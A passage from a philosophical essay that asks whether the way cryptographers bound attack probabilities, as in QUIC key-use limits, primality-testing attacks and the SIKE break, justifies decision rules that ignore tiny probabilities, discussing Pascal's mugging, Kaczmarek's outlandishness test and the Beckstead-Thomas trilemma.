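Bernstein also uses these attacks against what he calls the "attacker economist" approach, which calls a system secure if an attack costs more than the attacker gains. Lenstra and Verheul reasoned this way when they accepted that an attacker could have a thousandth of the chance of success for a thousandth of the cost. Bernstein replies that real attackers do not always weigh costs rationally, and that defenders can lose far more than attackers gain. He adds that people tend to quote the work needed to break one key when the attacker wants many. Breaking a single 160-bit elliptic-curve key takes 2^80 steps, but breaking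 a million takes only 2^90 in total, or 2^70 each. His objection seems strongest where defenders cannot limit their losses. A bank with a withdrawal limit on every card can use the economist approach fairly safely.

### From a budget to a limit on use

Internet standards apply the same arithmetic to keys in use. They rely on authenticated encryption, which hides a message and lets the recipient detect tampering. Each message gives an eavesdropper a little more to analyse, and each forged message the recipient checks gives the forger another try. A standard can cap the total probability that each attack succeeds, and require software to stop using a key after the number of messages that would reach that cap.

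QUIC is a protocol that carries web traffic. The IETF's *Using TLS to Secure QUIC*, known as RFC 9001, aims to keep the attacker's advantage to 2^-57. (The IETF, the Internet Engineering Task Force, publishes the technical standards for the Internet.) For AES-GCM, an eavesdropper who sees q packets of l blocks each has an advantage of roughly

2 × (q × l)² / 2^128

Setting this to 2^-57 gives q × l = 2^35. The largest possible packet has 2^12 blocks, so a sender must replace the key after protecting at most 2^23 packets, about 8.4 million. If no packet is longer than 2^11 bytes, which is closer to normal use, the limit rises to 2^28 packets.

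A forger who makes v attempts succeeds with probability at most about v × l / 2^121. With packets of the largest size, this bound reaches 2^-57 after 2^52 attempts, and the connection must then close. At a million forged packets per second, that would take about 143 years. For ChaCha20-Poly1305, another approved algorithm, the limit is 2^36 attempts, which would take 19 hours at the same rate. QUIC has to count failed attempts because its software discards bad packets and keeps the connection open. TLS, the standard encryption for web connections, closes the connection after one failure when it runs over the older TCP protocol, so the forger gets one try per connection.

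The software restarts its count of encrypted packets with each new key, but it counts failed packets over the whole connection. *New confidentiality and integrity limits*, a message to the QUIC working group, explains that the attacker's chance of a forgery has to be calculated across every key in the connection. The count of encrypted packets can restart because, for an eavesdropper, a new key is no different from a new connection, and users will send the same data either way.

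Changing keys reduces the eavesdropper's total advantage but not the forger's total chance. The eavesdropper's advantage grows with the square of the number of packets under one key. If a sender protects 2^33 packets of the largest size with a single key, the formula gives 2^-37. If the sender splits them evenly among 1,024 keys, each key contributes 2^-57 and the sum is 2^-47, about a thousand times smaller. The forger's chance grows only in proportion to his attempts, so spreading 2^52 attempts over 1,024 keys leaves his total chance at 2^-57. Resetting the count of his attempts with each new key would therefore allow him more attempts and a higher total chance.

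The latest guidance is the paper by Günther and colleagues, a draft of September 2026 from the Crypto Forum Research Group, part of a research body that works alongside the IETF. They work through an example with a target of 2^-50 and messages of up to 2^7 blocks, under a single key:

| Algorithm | Messages encrypted | Forgery attempts |
|---|---|---|
| AES-128-GCM | 2^32.5 | 2^64 |
| ChaCha20-Poly1305 | no limit | 2^46 |
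| AES-128-CCM | 2^30 | 2^30 |
| AES-128-CCM-8 | 2^30.4 | 2^13 |

The last algorithm uses the same 128-bit keys as two of the others, but its tags are only 64 bits long, so a blind forgery succeeds with probability 2^-64. A limit of 2^-51, half the target of 2^-50, therefore allows 2^13 (8,192) attempts, which a forger could send in a moment.

Günther and colleagues warn against using these figures when there is more than one key, which includes any system that replaces its keys. Their separate limits for that case allow 2^42 messages across all keys for the same target of 2^-50, if each AES-GCM key encrypts at most 2^20 messages. That is enough for about 4 million keys. Like Bernstein, they note that these limits concern the first forgery and that later ones may be easier.

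Multiplying the chance per try by the number of tries puts all these cases on one scale.

| Attack | Chance per try | Tries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random PIN on one stolen card | 10^-4 | 3, set by the bank | 3 × 10^-4 |
| Forgery, AES-128-CCM-8 | 2^-64 | 2^13, set by the recipient | 2^-51 |
| Forgery, AES-GCM in QUIC | 2^-109 | 2^52, set by the recipient | 2^-57 |
| Guessing one 128-bit key | 2^-128 | 2^80, set by the attacker's resources | 2^-48 |
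| Guessing any of 2^48 such keys | 2^-80 | 2^80, set by the attacker's resources | about 1 success expected |

Guessing has the smallest chance of success per try, 2^-128, but a larger total chance than either kind of forgery, because no defender can stop the attacker from guessing. A bound on one try does not measure safety until someone has counted the tries and the targets.

The arithmetic converts a target probability into a message count, but someone still has to choose the target. TLS uses 2^-60 for eavesdropping and 2^-57 for forgery, while Günther and colleagues leave the choice to each application. They suggest that a system with many keys could accept a higher total probability of a break than a system with one key, since an attacker who breaks one of many keys cannot choose whose it is. That judgement depends on who would be harmed and how badly, which the union bound does not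 measure.

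## Is ignoring a small probability the same as making one small?

Cryptographers and agents with a cutoff both disregard small probabilities. But a cryptographer first changes the system until an attack is unlikely to succeed, while an agent with a cutoff disregards a probability without doing anything to lower it. The probabilities also differ in where they come from, who decides how much is at stake, and how much they depend on assumptions. These differences weaken, to varying degrees, the argument that because cryptographers disregard 2^-128, an agent can use a cutoff such as θ = 10^-12.

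### What the defender can change

A designer who finds a 40-bit key too weak can switch to a 128-bit key. This lowers the chance that a single guess succeeds from 2^-40 to 2^-128, whatever anyone believes about it. If an agent assigns a probability of 10^-20 to a stranger keeping his promise, and ignores the promise because its cutoff is 10^-12, it doesn't change how likely the stranger is to keep his word.

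The agent could investigate the stranger instead, but it cannot expect this to lower its credence. Probability theory requires its present credence to equal the average of the credences it might hold afterwards, weighted by how likely each one is. If checking the story will probably push the credence below 10^-20, there must also be some chance that checking will raise it. A designer can be sure of lowering a guesser's chance, because each extra bit halves it.

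Cryptographers also ignore small probabilities. Once a designer has reduced an attacker's chance of success to 2^-48, he ships the product without planning for a lucky guess. But he chose that number and could have made it lower with little extra effort, whereas the agent has to apply its cutoff to probabilities it didn't choose.

### Where the number comes from

The probability 2^-128 comes from the defender's random draw of a key. An attacker can guess in any order without improving his odds on a single try, because the draw doesn't depend on his plans.

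An agent judges how much credence to give a stranger's promise from what it knows about strangers, promises and physics, not from a random draw. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on how to weigh severe risks from AI, treats the difference between measured and judged probabilities as one of degree. The engineers who warned of danger before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials to rely on, and risk managers often have to work with rough estimates from experts. Treating the difference this way seems right for most risks, but it is less reassuring when an adversary can choose the case that the expert has to judge.

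Software for testing prime numbers shows how much that choice can matter. Many public-key systems need large primes, and the usual check is the Miller-Rabin test. Each round of the test does a calculation with a chosen number, called a base. A prime always passes, while a composite number, which has smaller factors, passes for at most about a quarter of the possible bases. If the software picks its bases at random, a composite passes t rounds with probability at most (1/4)^t, which is 2^-80 for 40 rounds.

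Most composites pass far less often than that. When the software also picks the candidate at random, it can reach 2^-80 in fewer rounds, and in fewer still for larger numbers. By default, OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, ran 27 rounds on numbers below 150 bits and 2 on numbers of 1,300 bits or more.

In *Prime and Prejudice* (2018), Albrecht, Massimo and colleagues studied what happens when someone else supplies the number to be tested, as a server may do when two parties set up a shared key. They looked for an odd x such that 2x + 1 and 4x + 1 are both prime, and multiplied the two. The product is composite but passes each round of the primality test with a probability of almost exactly 1/4. A 2,048-bit product therefore passed OpenSSL's two rounds with probability 1/16, although the documented failure rate was below 2^-80. That rate was correct for random numbers, but Albrecht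 and colleagues found no warning in the documentation about deliberately chosen ones. OpenSSL also used the fewest rounds on the largest numbers, which helped an attacker.

In some libraries the attacker could do even better because the bases were predictable. GNU GMP started its random number generator in the same state every time, so the bases depended only on the number being tested. Several others drew their bases from a fixed list of primes, and Albrecht and colleagues built composites that pass the test for every prime on the list.

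| Library | Documented chance of accepting a composite | Highest rate achieved with chosen composites |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | below 2^-80 | 1/16 |
| GNU GMP | (1/4)^t | 100% for up to 15 rounds |
| LibTomCrypt | (1/4)^t | 100% |
| JavaScript Big Number | below (1/2)^t | 100% |
| Java | below (1/2)^t | 0% for numbers of 100 bits or more |

Java did well because it adds a second kind of test, and nobody has found a composite that passes both or proved that none exists. *A Performant, Misuse-Resistant API for Primality Testing* (Massimo and Paterson, 2020) later offered a test that is right with probability at least 1 - 2^-128 for every input, including those chosen by an attacker. Miller-Rabin alone needs 64 rounds with random bases to guarantee the same.

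An agent's credence resembles the documented figure for OpenSSL. Suppose the agent is well calibrated on everyday messages, so about one in a million of the claims it rates at 10^-6 are true. That calibration tells us little about a message that somebody wrote to get a higher rating than it deserves. Massimo and Paterson could repair the primality test because the tester can always draw fresh random bases, and a composite must pass the test with those bases to be accepted as prime. The agent has no comparable check for a promise about magic powers.

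### Who names the stakes

A cryptographer takes the possible loss as given, since an attacker cannot make the data more valuable by announcing a larger figure. A mugger, in contrast, names the reward that the agent will miss by ignoring him.

A cutoff does not remove this advantage. Let c be the price the mugger asks, u the reward he promises and p the agent's credence in the promise. If p is at least θ, the agent keeps the promise in its calculation, and

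p × u ≥ θ × u > c whenever u > c/θ

The argument works for any θ above zero. For a price of 5 units, lowering the cutoff from 10^-12 to 10^-30 raises the sum the mugger must beat from 5 × 10^12 to 5 × 10^30 units, so he has to add 18 zeros to his offer. The muggers in Russell's story ask for the agent's credence, but he doesn't need to. If he knows θ and can raise the agent's credence to θ, he can name a sum large enough to make the agent pay.

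He may not need magic for this. If one unit is a happy day, as in Bostrom's version, 5 × 10^12 units is roughly 600 happy days for each of the world's 8 billion people. A stranger who claims to have found a cheap treatment for a common disease is promising something on that scale. The claim is probably false, but an agent would need unusual confidence to give it a probability below one in a trillion.

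Outlandish promises are harder to get past the cutoff. To raise a credence from 10^-20 to 10^-12, he needs evidence that is about 10^8 times more likely if he is honest than if he is lying. Suppose the agent thinks a liar could fake a convincing demonstration one time in a hundred. A single demonstration can then multiply the odds by at most a hundred, raising the credence to no more than about 10^-18.

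Cryptographers would also struggle to choose a key length if attackers could set the size of the loss. Suppose a designer wants the attacker's chance of success multiplied by the loss to stay below a tolerable amount. Each time the loss grows tenfold, the key needs about 3.3 more bits. If an attacker could make the loss ten times larger by typing another zero, the designer would have to keep lengthening the key forever. Lenstra and Verheul could settle on a length partly because a company can't lose more than it is worth.

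### What the number takes for granted

The figure 2^-128 also depends on assumptions: that the cipher has no unknown weakness, that the software works as intended, and that the key really was random. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out how to account for such assumptions. They were writing about catastrophes to which scientists assign very low probabilities. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the scientists' argument is sound, then

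P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A report usually gives only P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. In one example, that figure is one in a billion, but the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is therefore one in a million, which makes the overall probability about a thousand times higher than the report's figure.

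Now let X be the break of a 128-bit system by a single guess, and let A mean that the assumptions hold. Suppose, purely for illustration, that they have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, and that an attacker then has a 1 in 10 chance of breaking the system:

P(X) ≈ 2^-128 + (1/10 × 1/1,000) ≈ 10^-4

The second term is about 10^34 times larger than the first. An attacker who makes 2^80 guesses raises the first term to 2^-48, but the second is still about 28 billion times larger. Moving to a 256-bit key would make no noticeable difference.

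The 1 in 1,000 is a guess, but there is some evidence for it. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model suggesting that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received the scrutiny that the top journals do, and many flawed papers never need retracting. From studies of hospital drug doses, where the calculations are simple and lives depend on them, they infer that a 10^-3 chance of error per simple calculation is not unreasonable. They also examine a roughly 30-step argument that a particle collider's risk of destroying the Earth was below 2 × 10^-9 per year. If each step had a 10^-4 chance of containing an error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed.

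Physicists have quoted figures even closer to the cryptographer's. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10^-40 (about 2^-133). The paper accepts that anyone could safely ignore such a chance, then examines how likely the estimate is to be wrong.

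An estimate that is wrong could be too high or too low, but Ord and colleagues argue that when it is already close to zero, almost any other value is higher. They agree that nobody can rule out error completely, but a second, independent argument reduces the chance that every argument fails. Mangano and a co-author did something like this in their published analysis, which gives no probability but offers three lines of defence, each of which matters only if the ones before it fail.

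The illustrative 2^-128 is the larger term only if the chance that the assumptions fail is below about 3 × 10^-39. I doubt that any cryptographer would claim this even for AES, and the theory does not require it, since the assumptions in a concrete security claim are kept separate from its ε. A cutoff, however, applies to everything the agent believes, including its doubts about its own reasoning. Comparing θ with 2^-128 therefore compares a credence that takes all doubts into account with a number that leaves some out.

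Those doubts can also raise the agent's credence in a stranger's promise above the cutoff. Suppose the agent's reasoning about strangers gives the promise a probability of 10^-20, but there is a one in a thousand chance that this reasoning is badly wrong, in which case the probability should be 10^-6. The overall credence is then about 10^-9, a thousand times larger than θ. A defender of cutoffs can fairly question the 10^-6, because being wrong about physics gives the agent little reason to believe this particular man, who is making one of countless possible promises. In cryptography the corresponding figure may be quite high, because capable people are looking for the mistake that would let them break the system.

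### How SIKE failed

In 2022 two researchers found a mistake of this sort in SIKE (Supersingular Isogeny Key Encapsulation), which was based on a 2011 method called SIDH. SIKE let two parties agree on a secret key and was meant to resist quantum computers. Its security depended on how hard it was to find a secret map, called an isogeny, between two elliptic curves. Each party also published where its secret map sent certain points, so that both could compute the same key.

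Costello's 2021 white paper, *The Case for SIKE*, summed up the first ten years as "a decade unscathed". Costello belonged to the SIKE team and admitted to a strong bias. He put the best known attack on SIKEp434, the smallest version, at between 2^117 and 2^135 steps on an ordinary computer, depending on how much memory the attacker had. Earlier researchers had used the published points to attack lopsided variants of the scheme, but he quoted two specialists who thought it "extremely unlikely" that this approach could work against SIKE itself. Some of his colleagues felt that the scheme would be purer without those points, but Costello counted them as a success.

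Costello quoted two people who doubted SIKE. Bernstein said it scared him because it was too new, and a NIST researcher asked, "Who knows here?" Costello replied that a problem should be judged by how long it has gone without any improvement in the attacks. He listed older problems, including factoring and discrete logarithms, whose early security estimates had not lasted ten years, and took the contrast as a point in SIKE's favour. One could equally have read the list as evidence that new assumptions often fail.

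NIST moved SIKE into the fourth round of its competition for new standards on 5 July 2022. According to Communications of the ACM, Castryck and Decru told the SIKE team about their attack on 22 July and made it public on 30 July. The attack, described in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, combined the published points with a theorem from 1997. Their program recovered a SIKEp434 key in about 62 minutes on a single processor core. It also broke two deliberately weakened versions, for which Microsoft had offered $5,000 and $50,000, in about 4 and 6 minutes.

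At a few billion operations per second, an hour's work on one core is around 2^43 operations, so the estimate had been too high by more than 70 bits. Larger keys gave little protection:

| Version | Estimated cost of best attack in 2021 | Time taken in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| SIKEp434 | 2^117 | 62 minutes |
| SIKEp503 | 2^142 | 2 hours 19 minutes |
| SIKEp610 | 2^183 | 8 hours 15 minutes |
| SIKEp751 | 2^235 | 20 hours 37 minutes |

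The estimates are Costello's and assume an attacker with an enormous memory and an ordinary computer. Going from the smallest version to the largest was supposed to make an attack 2^118 times harder, but it made the new attack take about 20 times longer.

David Jao, who led the SIKE submission, accepted the result within hours of its publication. In *Key recovery attack on SIDH* (Jao, 2022), he mentioned a change that might block the attack, but warned that "attacks always get better, never worse." The designers now say on the project's website, *Supersingular Isogeny Key Encapsulation*, that nobody should use SIKE or SIDH.

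SIKE was younger and less studied than AES, and public testing exposed its weakness before it became a standard. NIST protects itself against a similar failure by not relying on a single method. In NIST's report on the fourth round, Alagic, Bros and colleagues chose a system called HQC to "augment and diversify" the available methods. Red Hot Cyber, a trade site, quotes NIST's Dustin Moody as saying that NIST wanted a backup based on different mathematics from ML-KEM. If a user combined two unrelated systems so that an attacker had to break both, and each had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of resting on a false assumption, both assumptions would fail with probability 10^-6, which is much smaller than 1 in 1,000 but still far larger than 2^-128.

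### What may carry over

These objections apply much more to borrowing the cryptographer's number than to borrowing the method behind it. The cryptographer specifies who the attacker is, counts how many tries the attacker gets, and works out what resources each try takes.

These questions are useful for analyzing a mugging even without a cutoff. The attacker is anyone who can send the agent a message, and he can try as often as he likes on every copy of the agent he can reach. He can make the promise larger with no effort, while offering evidence or leaving a deposit may take considerable effort or money. An agent that pays for unsupported promises should therefore expect to receive many of them, which gives it a reason to refuse whether its credence is 10^-9 or 10^-20.

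That reason doesn't apply when nobody gains from the agent's belief. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate of about one in a billion per year for a large asteroid impact. Governments spend large sums on assessing this danger, but nobody made it up to get that money. With a cutoff slightly above 10^-9, an agent would ignore both the annual asteroid risk and the mugger's promise, although a cryptographer's questions would distinguish the two.

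Ord and colleagues faced a related objection, that worrying about flawed arguments would rule out even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that dropping it won't end the world. They replied that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, so the two chances cancel. This reply helps with the pencil but less with a mugger, because he has said which action he will reward.

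### Long shots worth taking

The philosopher Patrick Kaczmarek argues that probability alone cannot separate a mugging from a long shot worth taking. Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal’s Mugger*, an unpublished draft, compares two offers, each of which costs only pocket change:

- In Mugger, a shifty man promises to cast a spell that will save a quadrillion people in another dimension.
- In Moonshot, a warlord is withholding medicine that would save millions of children. She promises to release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days' time.

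Kaczmarek would walk away from the man and take the warlord's offer, and he thinks many people would too. He stipulates that the two offers have equal expected value, so expected utility theory treats them alike. If the agent also gives both the same credence, a cutoff treats them alike too, because both credences fall on the same side of θ.

The same problem arises even if the cutoff is placed between the chance of snow in Los Angeles and the far smaller chance of a working spell. Suppose the warlord will release the medicine if a fair coin lands heads 41 times in a row. The chance is 2^-41, or about 4.5 × 10^-13, which is below our θ of 10^-12. The agent must then refuse to pay even a cent, however many children would be saved, although nobody doubts that the children or the medicine exist.

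Kaczmarek instead looks at how much the agent would have to change its picture of the world if the outcome happened. A run of heads would be surprising but would fit everything the agent believes about coins, while a working spell would force it to throw out much of what it believes about nature. He first considers letting an agent ignore any outcome far enough from its best model of the world, but finds that this goes wrong when the agent is torn between models. Suppose a device would destroy the world if string theory is true and do nothing if a rival theory is, and the agent gives each theory a 50% chance. On average the disaster is fairly far from the agent's models, so the rule might let it switch the device on.

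He therefore calls an outcome outlandish only if it happens solely in models that the agent scarcely believes, even taken together. The agent may ignore outlandish outcomes but must weigh all others in the usual way. The spell is outlandish in this sense, but the snow and the disaster in the garage are not.

On this view, a lucky guess at a 128-bit key is a long shot like the snow. It is consistent with what everyone believes about keys, and Kaczmarek's principle doesn't permit ignoring it. Cryptographers can still ignore it because they know what would be lost if the key were guessed, and that loss multiplied by 2^-128 is too small to matter. The comparison with cryptography therefore gives little support to a rule that ignores small probabilities regardless of the stakes.

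Kaczmarek's principle takes away the mugger's ability to make up for an implausible story with a bigger reward, since he will eventually have to promise more than any person could deliver. Kaczmarek does not claim that this makes an agent safe from fraud. The warlord could be lying about the medicine, and the stranger with the cheap treatment for a common disease might never have to promise that much and could still succeed. Kaczmarek also admits a problem with merely permitting agents to ignore outlandish outcomes. If two outlandish bets are equally unlikely but one offers twice the reward, an agent could ignore the better bet and take the worse one. Requiring agents to ignore both would avoid this, but he is reluctant to rule out gambling on outlandish outcomes altogether.

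In a note, Kaczmarek says that Martin Smith has independently proposed another test that doesn't rely on probability alone, and suspects that the two tests would give different results for Moonshot. Kaczmarek's test still needs a numerical cutoff, though it applies to models instead of outcomes. The agent has to decide how small a share of its credence counts as "tiny", and Kaczmarek does not say where to set that threshold.

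## Does cryptographic bookkeeping answer the objections to cutoffs?

Critics of cutoffs object that the value of θ seems arbitrary, that an agent can overlook a serious risk by dividing it into pieces that each fall below θ, and that a series of choices that each follow the rule can leave the agent worse off than it needed to be. Cryptographers' bookkeeping methods help with divided risks, provided somebody has already decided which risks should be grouped together. They help much less with the choice of θ or with series of choices.

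### Why not a cutoff ten times higher?

Cryptographers can't give a reason for exactly 128 bits either. Official targets of 112, 120 and 128 bits exist side by side, although a 128-bit key takes 65,536 times as much work to find as a 112-bit key. This does little harm, because a wide range of key lengths is easy for users to handle but impractical for attackers to break. Even an attacker who could test keys as fast as the world's Bitcoin miners compute hashes would have only about a 1 in 131,000 chance of finding a 112-bit key in a year. Longer keys add very little work for the user, so a designer can pick a round number well within that range.

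A defender of cutoffs wants a similar gap between the smallest probabilities worth acting on and the largest credence a mugger can reach, and at first sight there seems to be one.

| Possibility | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Engine failure causes a fatal airliner crash, per flight | below 10^-6 |
| One vote decides an election with 10 million voters | 10^-7 to 10^-6 |
| A large asteroid hits the Earth, per year | 10^-9 |
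| Bostrom's mugger keeps his word | 10^-16 |
| The stranger in the worked case keeps his word | 10^-20 |

Airlines train pilots for engine failure, people vote, and governments track asteroids, and few people think any of them has fallen for a Pascal's mugging. A cutoff anywhere between 10^-10 and 10^-15 would allow these practices and still dismiss both strangers. If the table were complete, choosing 10^-12 over 10^-11 would matter no more than choosing 128 bits over 125.

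But the mugger can choose a story whose probability starts far above 10^-12, such as having found a cheap treatment for a common disease. Doubts about the agent's own reasoning can also raise the 10^-20 in the worked case to about 10^-9, the same as the asteroid's probability. A person guessing a random key can't improve the odds by telling a different story.

The lower limit on worthwhile probabilities is no easier to defend. Suppose ten million hours of work would remove a one in ten million risk of a catastrophe. Each hour removes only 10^-14, which is below θ, yet the whole programme may be well worth the effort. Voting raises the same difficulty. If an electorate grew and the chance of casting the deciding vote shrank in proportion, the larger number of people affected would make up for the smaller chance, so the case for voting would be no weaker once the electorate passed a trillion.

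Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, doubt that any cutoff could exclude all the objectionable long shots and nothing else. An agent with a cutoff of 0.00001 and unbounded value would still give up any guaranteed benefit for a 0.000011 chance of some larger one. That bet seems hardly better than the same bet at a probability of 0.00001.

A cutoff also makes tiny differences in probability matter enormously. Kosonen's doctoral thesis, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022), shows how somebody could profit from this. If θ is 10^-12 and the prize is 10^15 units, a ticket with exactly a 10^-12 chance of winning is worth 1,000 units to the agent, but a ticket whose chance is smaller by one part in a million is worth nothing. An agent holding the worse ticket would pay almost 1,000 units to exchange it for the better one. Under expected utility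 theory, the extra 10^-18 chance of winning is worth a thousandth of a unit.

This doesn't happen at a cryptographer's limit, because the limit guides the design without changing how anyone values the result. A 127-bit key is half as hard to find as a 128-bit key. A designer who values it half as much, or considers it only slightly worse, has no reason to pay a fortune for the last bit.

One could soften the cutoff. Kosonen discusses Monton's suggestion that an agent should also reduce probabilities just above θ, though not to zero. This lowers the price the agent will pay for a ticket just above θ, but a large enough prize can raise it again. Beckstead and Thomas mention the possibility of a vague cutoff, to match the vagueness in people's judgements about which long shots are objectionable. That seems reasonable as a description of those judgements, but an agent that has to accept or refuse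 an offer still has to treat the probability as either above or below the cutoff.

### Which risks belong together?

A 1 in 100 risk per century is about 1 in 5.2 billion per minute if the rate is constant. An agent that used Tarsney's rough figure of one in a billion as its cutoff, and judged each minute separately, would ignore the risk for the whole century. If θ were 10^-12, the agent would still count the risk in each minute, which is about 2 × 10^-10. But software can make decisions many times a second, and the risk in a tenth of a second is about 3 × 10^-13, which is below that cutoff too.

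Cryptographers set a limit on the total risk, then divide it among the users and tries. An agent that also applied its cutoff to the total would add up the risk over the century, get 1 in 100, and take it seriously.

The method depends on a cryptographic game's exact definition of a win for the attacker, such as forging any message under any key in one connection. The designer uses this definition to determine which probabilities to add, so an attacker can't change the list by describing his attack differently. An agent that has to deal with everything from road traffic to asteroids has no such definition unless somebody supplies one.

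If the definition is too narrow, the agent again ignores the risk, and anyone who gains from that can ask it to approve one shipment, or one minute of operation, at a time. A definition that is too broad lets the agent ignore hardly anything, because the chance that something terrible happens somewhere this century is close to 1. The probabilities of separate muggings also add up. If a billion strangers each make a separate promise to which the agent assigns credence 10^-20, the chance that at least one is honest could be as high as 10^-11, which is ten times θ, and the agent would have to take the promises seriously as a group even though it could dismiss each one alone.

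Adding too broadly can even make events beyond the agent's reach affect its choices. Beckstead and Thomas describe a problem of this kind that affects every theory that refuses the longest shots. Suppose that an unlikely event, with probability 0.999 × 10^-12, would save one person in another galaxy, whatever the agent does. The agent has two options:

- It can arrange for the same event to save a billion more people here.
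- It can create a separate 0.002 × 10^-12 chance of saving one person here.

The agent ignores the billion rescues because they stay below θ. It prefers the separate chance because that brings the total probability that somebody is saved to 1.001 × 10^-12, just above θ. Yet the separate chance is about 500 times less likely to save anyone here, and it would save one person instead of a billion.

The same trouble arises within a single decision. In a lottery with 10^13 tickets, one of which is certain to win, each ticket has a 10^-13 chance of winning a different prize, so every outcome falls below θ. An agent that ignored them all would have nothing left to evaluate. "Ten years of happy life" could likewise count as one outcome or as a vast number of slightly different lives, each with a probability below θ. Beckstead and Thomas object that an agent following the simple rule would accept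 a good bet under one description and assign it no value under the other.

The philosopher Nicholas Smith, who defended neglecting small probabilities in 2014, can avoid the lottery problem. Kosonen describes his view as permitting agents to neglect small probabilities, not requiring them to. Smith was partly concerned with the Pasadena game, which is related to the St. Petersburg game and has an expected value that depends on the order in which its infinitely many terms are added. According to Kosonen, Smith's view lets an agent facing finitely many outcomes set the cutoff below all the relevant probabilities. An agent in the lottery could set it at 10^-14 and ignore nothing.

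This works for the lottery but removes the protection against muggers. A mugging can have just two outcomes, since the stranger either keeps his promise or doesn't. If the agent puts the cutoff below 10^-20, it takes the promise into account and pays. Smith's restriction suits someone trying to make sense of infinite games, but an agent that needs protection from strangers would have to ignore larger probabilities than the restriction allows.

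Beckstead and Thomas offer a better repair, which they call tail discounting. The agent ranks the outcomes from worst to best and gives almost no weight to an outcome if the total probability of doing at least that well, or at least that badly, is below θ. Like a cryptographer, the agent adds up the probabilities before comparing the total with the threshold. In the lottery, if the prizes run from 1 unit to 10^13 units, the agent discounts only the nine best tickets and the nine worst. It also discounts the mugger's promise, which is the best possible outcome and has a probability of only 10^-20.

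The repair has problems of its own. Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, uses lotteries in which every outcome is improbable to argue that the agent needs a procedure for deciding which outcomes to ignore. ("Nicolausian discounting" is Monton's name for the cutoff rule, after Nicolaus Bernoulli.) Cibinel argues that any precise procedure, including tail discounting, either leads the agent to pursue tiny chances again or gives it circular preferences. An agent with circular preferences prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so someone can lead it back to the option it started with, charging a small fee for each exchange. Cibinel also argues that letting the cutoff vary with the context doesn't avoid the dilemma.

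### Adding over a lifetime

Tail discounting adds up outcomes within one decision but gives no way to combine decisions made at different times. Kaj Sotala's lifetime rule provides one, since it lets an agent ignore an event only if the agent should expect it less than once in its life.

The order is right, but the limit of one event is far too lax for serious harms. Suppose crossing a road without looking carries an 8 in a million chance of serious injury. Someone who does this every day for 60 years makes about 21,900 crossings and should expect about 0.18 injuries. That is less than one, so the rule would let him stop looking, although he has about a 16% chance of being seriously injured at least once. Sotala considered other limits for people who are more averse to risk. A cryptographer would set the limit according to how much harm one success does, as a service does when it allows a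 total break-in probability of 2^-40 rather than one expected break-in.

A lifetime is also an odd boundary for harms to other people. If a large asteroid strikes about once in a billion years, no individual should expect to see one, so everybody who followed the rule would ignore the risk.

Looking at many decisions together may even weaken the case for a cutoff. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, argues that all but the most risk-averse agents, when considering a long series of decisions, would prefer always to choose the option with the highest expected value. This is persuasive when good and bad luck have time to even out, but in a case Kosonen gives, they don't. Every fifty years, Satan offers to toss a biased coin. If it lands tails, everyone on Earth suffers for the next fifty years, and if it lands heads, he creates an unimaginable number of happy planets. Over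 20 million offers, the chance of heads ever coming up is one in a googolplex (10^(10^100)). Accepting every time has the higher expected value, but an agent that does so will almost certainly lose every time. An agent that added up the chances of heads over the whole series would still find the total far below θ and refuse.

### Fifty thousand good trades

Beckstead and Thomas open their paper with a series of trades that poses a problem for every theory of risk. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and keeps making offers that multiply the years by ten and lower the chance by 0.1%. Each trade looks excellent. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than a 1 in 10^21 chance of working, and dies that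 night.

They prove that any theory must accept one of three unattractive conclusions:

- Reckless theories give up a sure benefit, however good, for an arbitrarily small chance of a sufficiently large one.
- Timid theories sometimes refuse an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny drop in its probability.
- Non-transitive theories allow A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

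The proof uses a chain of tickets that starts with a certain prize. If a theory isn't timid, a large enough gain can always make a slight drop in probability worth accepting, so each ticket can be better than the one before it while the probability falls to any level above zero. If the theory is also transitive, the last ticket must be better than the first, so the theory is reckless.

A cutoff makes an agent timid, but only once the probability reaches θ. With θ at 10^-12, an agent that values years without limit accepts the first 27,617 trades. It then refuses ten times as many years for a chance only 0.1% smaller, and keeps a ticket with about a one in a trillion chance of working, so it will still almost certainly die that night.

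A budget could stop the agent much sooner, and at a far better point. If the agent accepted at most a 1% chance of losing its guaranteed year over the whole series, it would stop after ten trades with a 99% chance of ten billion years. But it would still have to refuse the eleventh trade, which offers ten times as many years for a 0.1% lower chance of getting them. The budget is a sensible way to choose where to be timid, but it doesn't remove the trilemma.

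### Can judging choices together stop a money pump?

Smith and Monton have a defence that resembles the cryptographer's method. In the 2016 paper "Probabilities cannot be rationally neglected", the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs criticized Smith's view with a problem about choices over time. According to Kosonen, Smith and Monton both replied that an agent should evaluate relevantly similar choices together.

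This reply handles many series of choices. Suppose that an agent earns one unit each time it presses a button that has a 5 × 10^-13 chance of destroying a city. The risk from each press is below θ, so an agent that judges each press separately will keep pressing. At a million presses per second, it would make 10^12 presses in under 12 days, with a 39% chance of destroying the city. An agent that judges the presses together refuses to press the button. Someone still has to decide which choices are relevantly similar, which is easy here because every press risks the same city.

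Kosonen argues that this defence fails against some money pumps. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* describes a money-pump argument as showing that an otherwise rational agent would pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what choices it would face. The conclusion is that preferences that lead to this are irrational.

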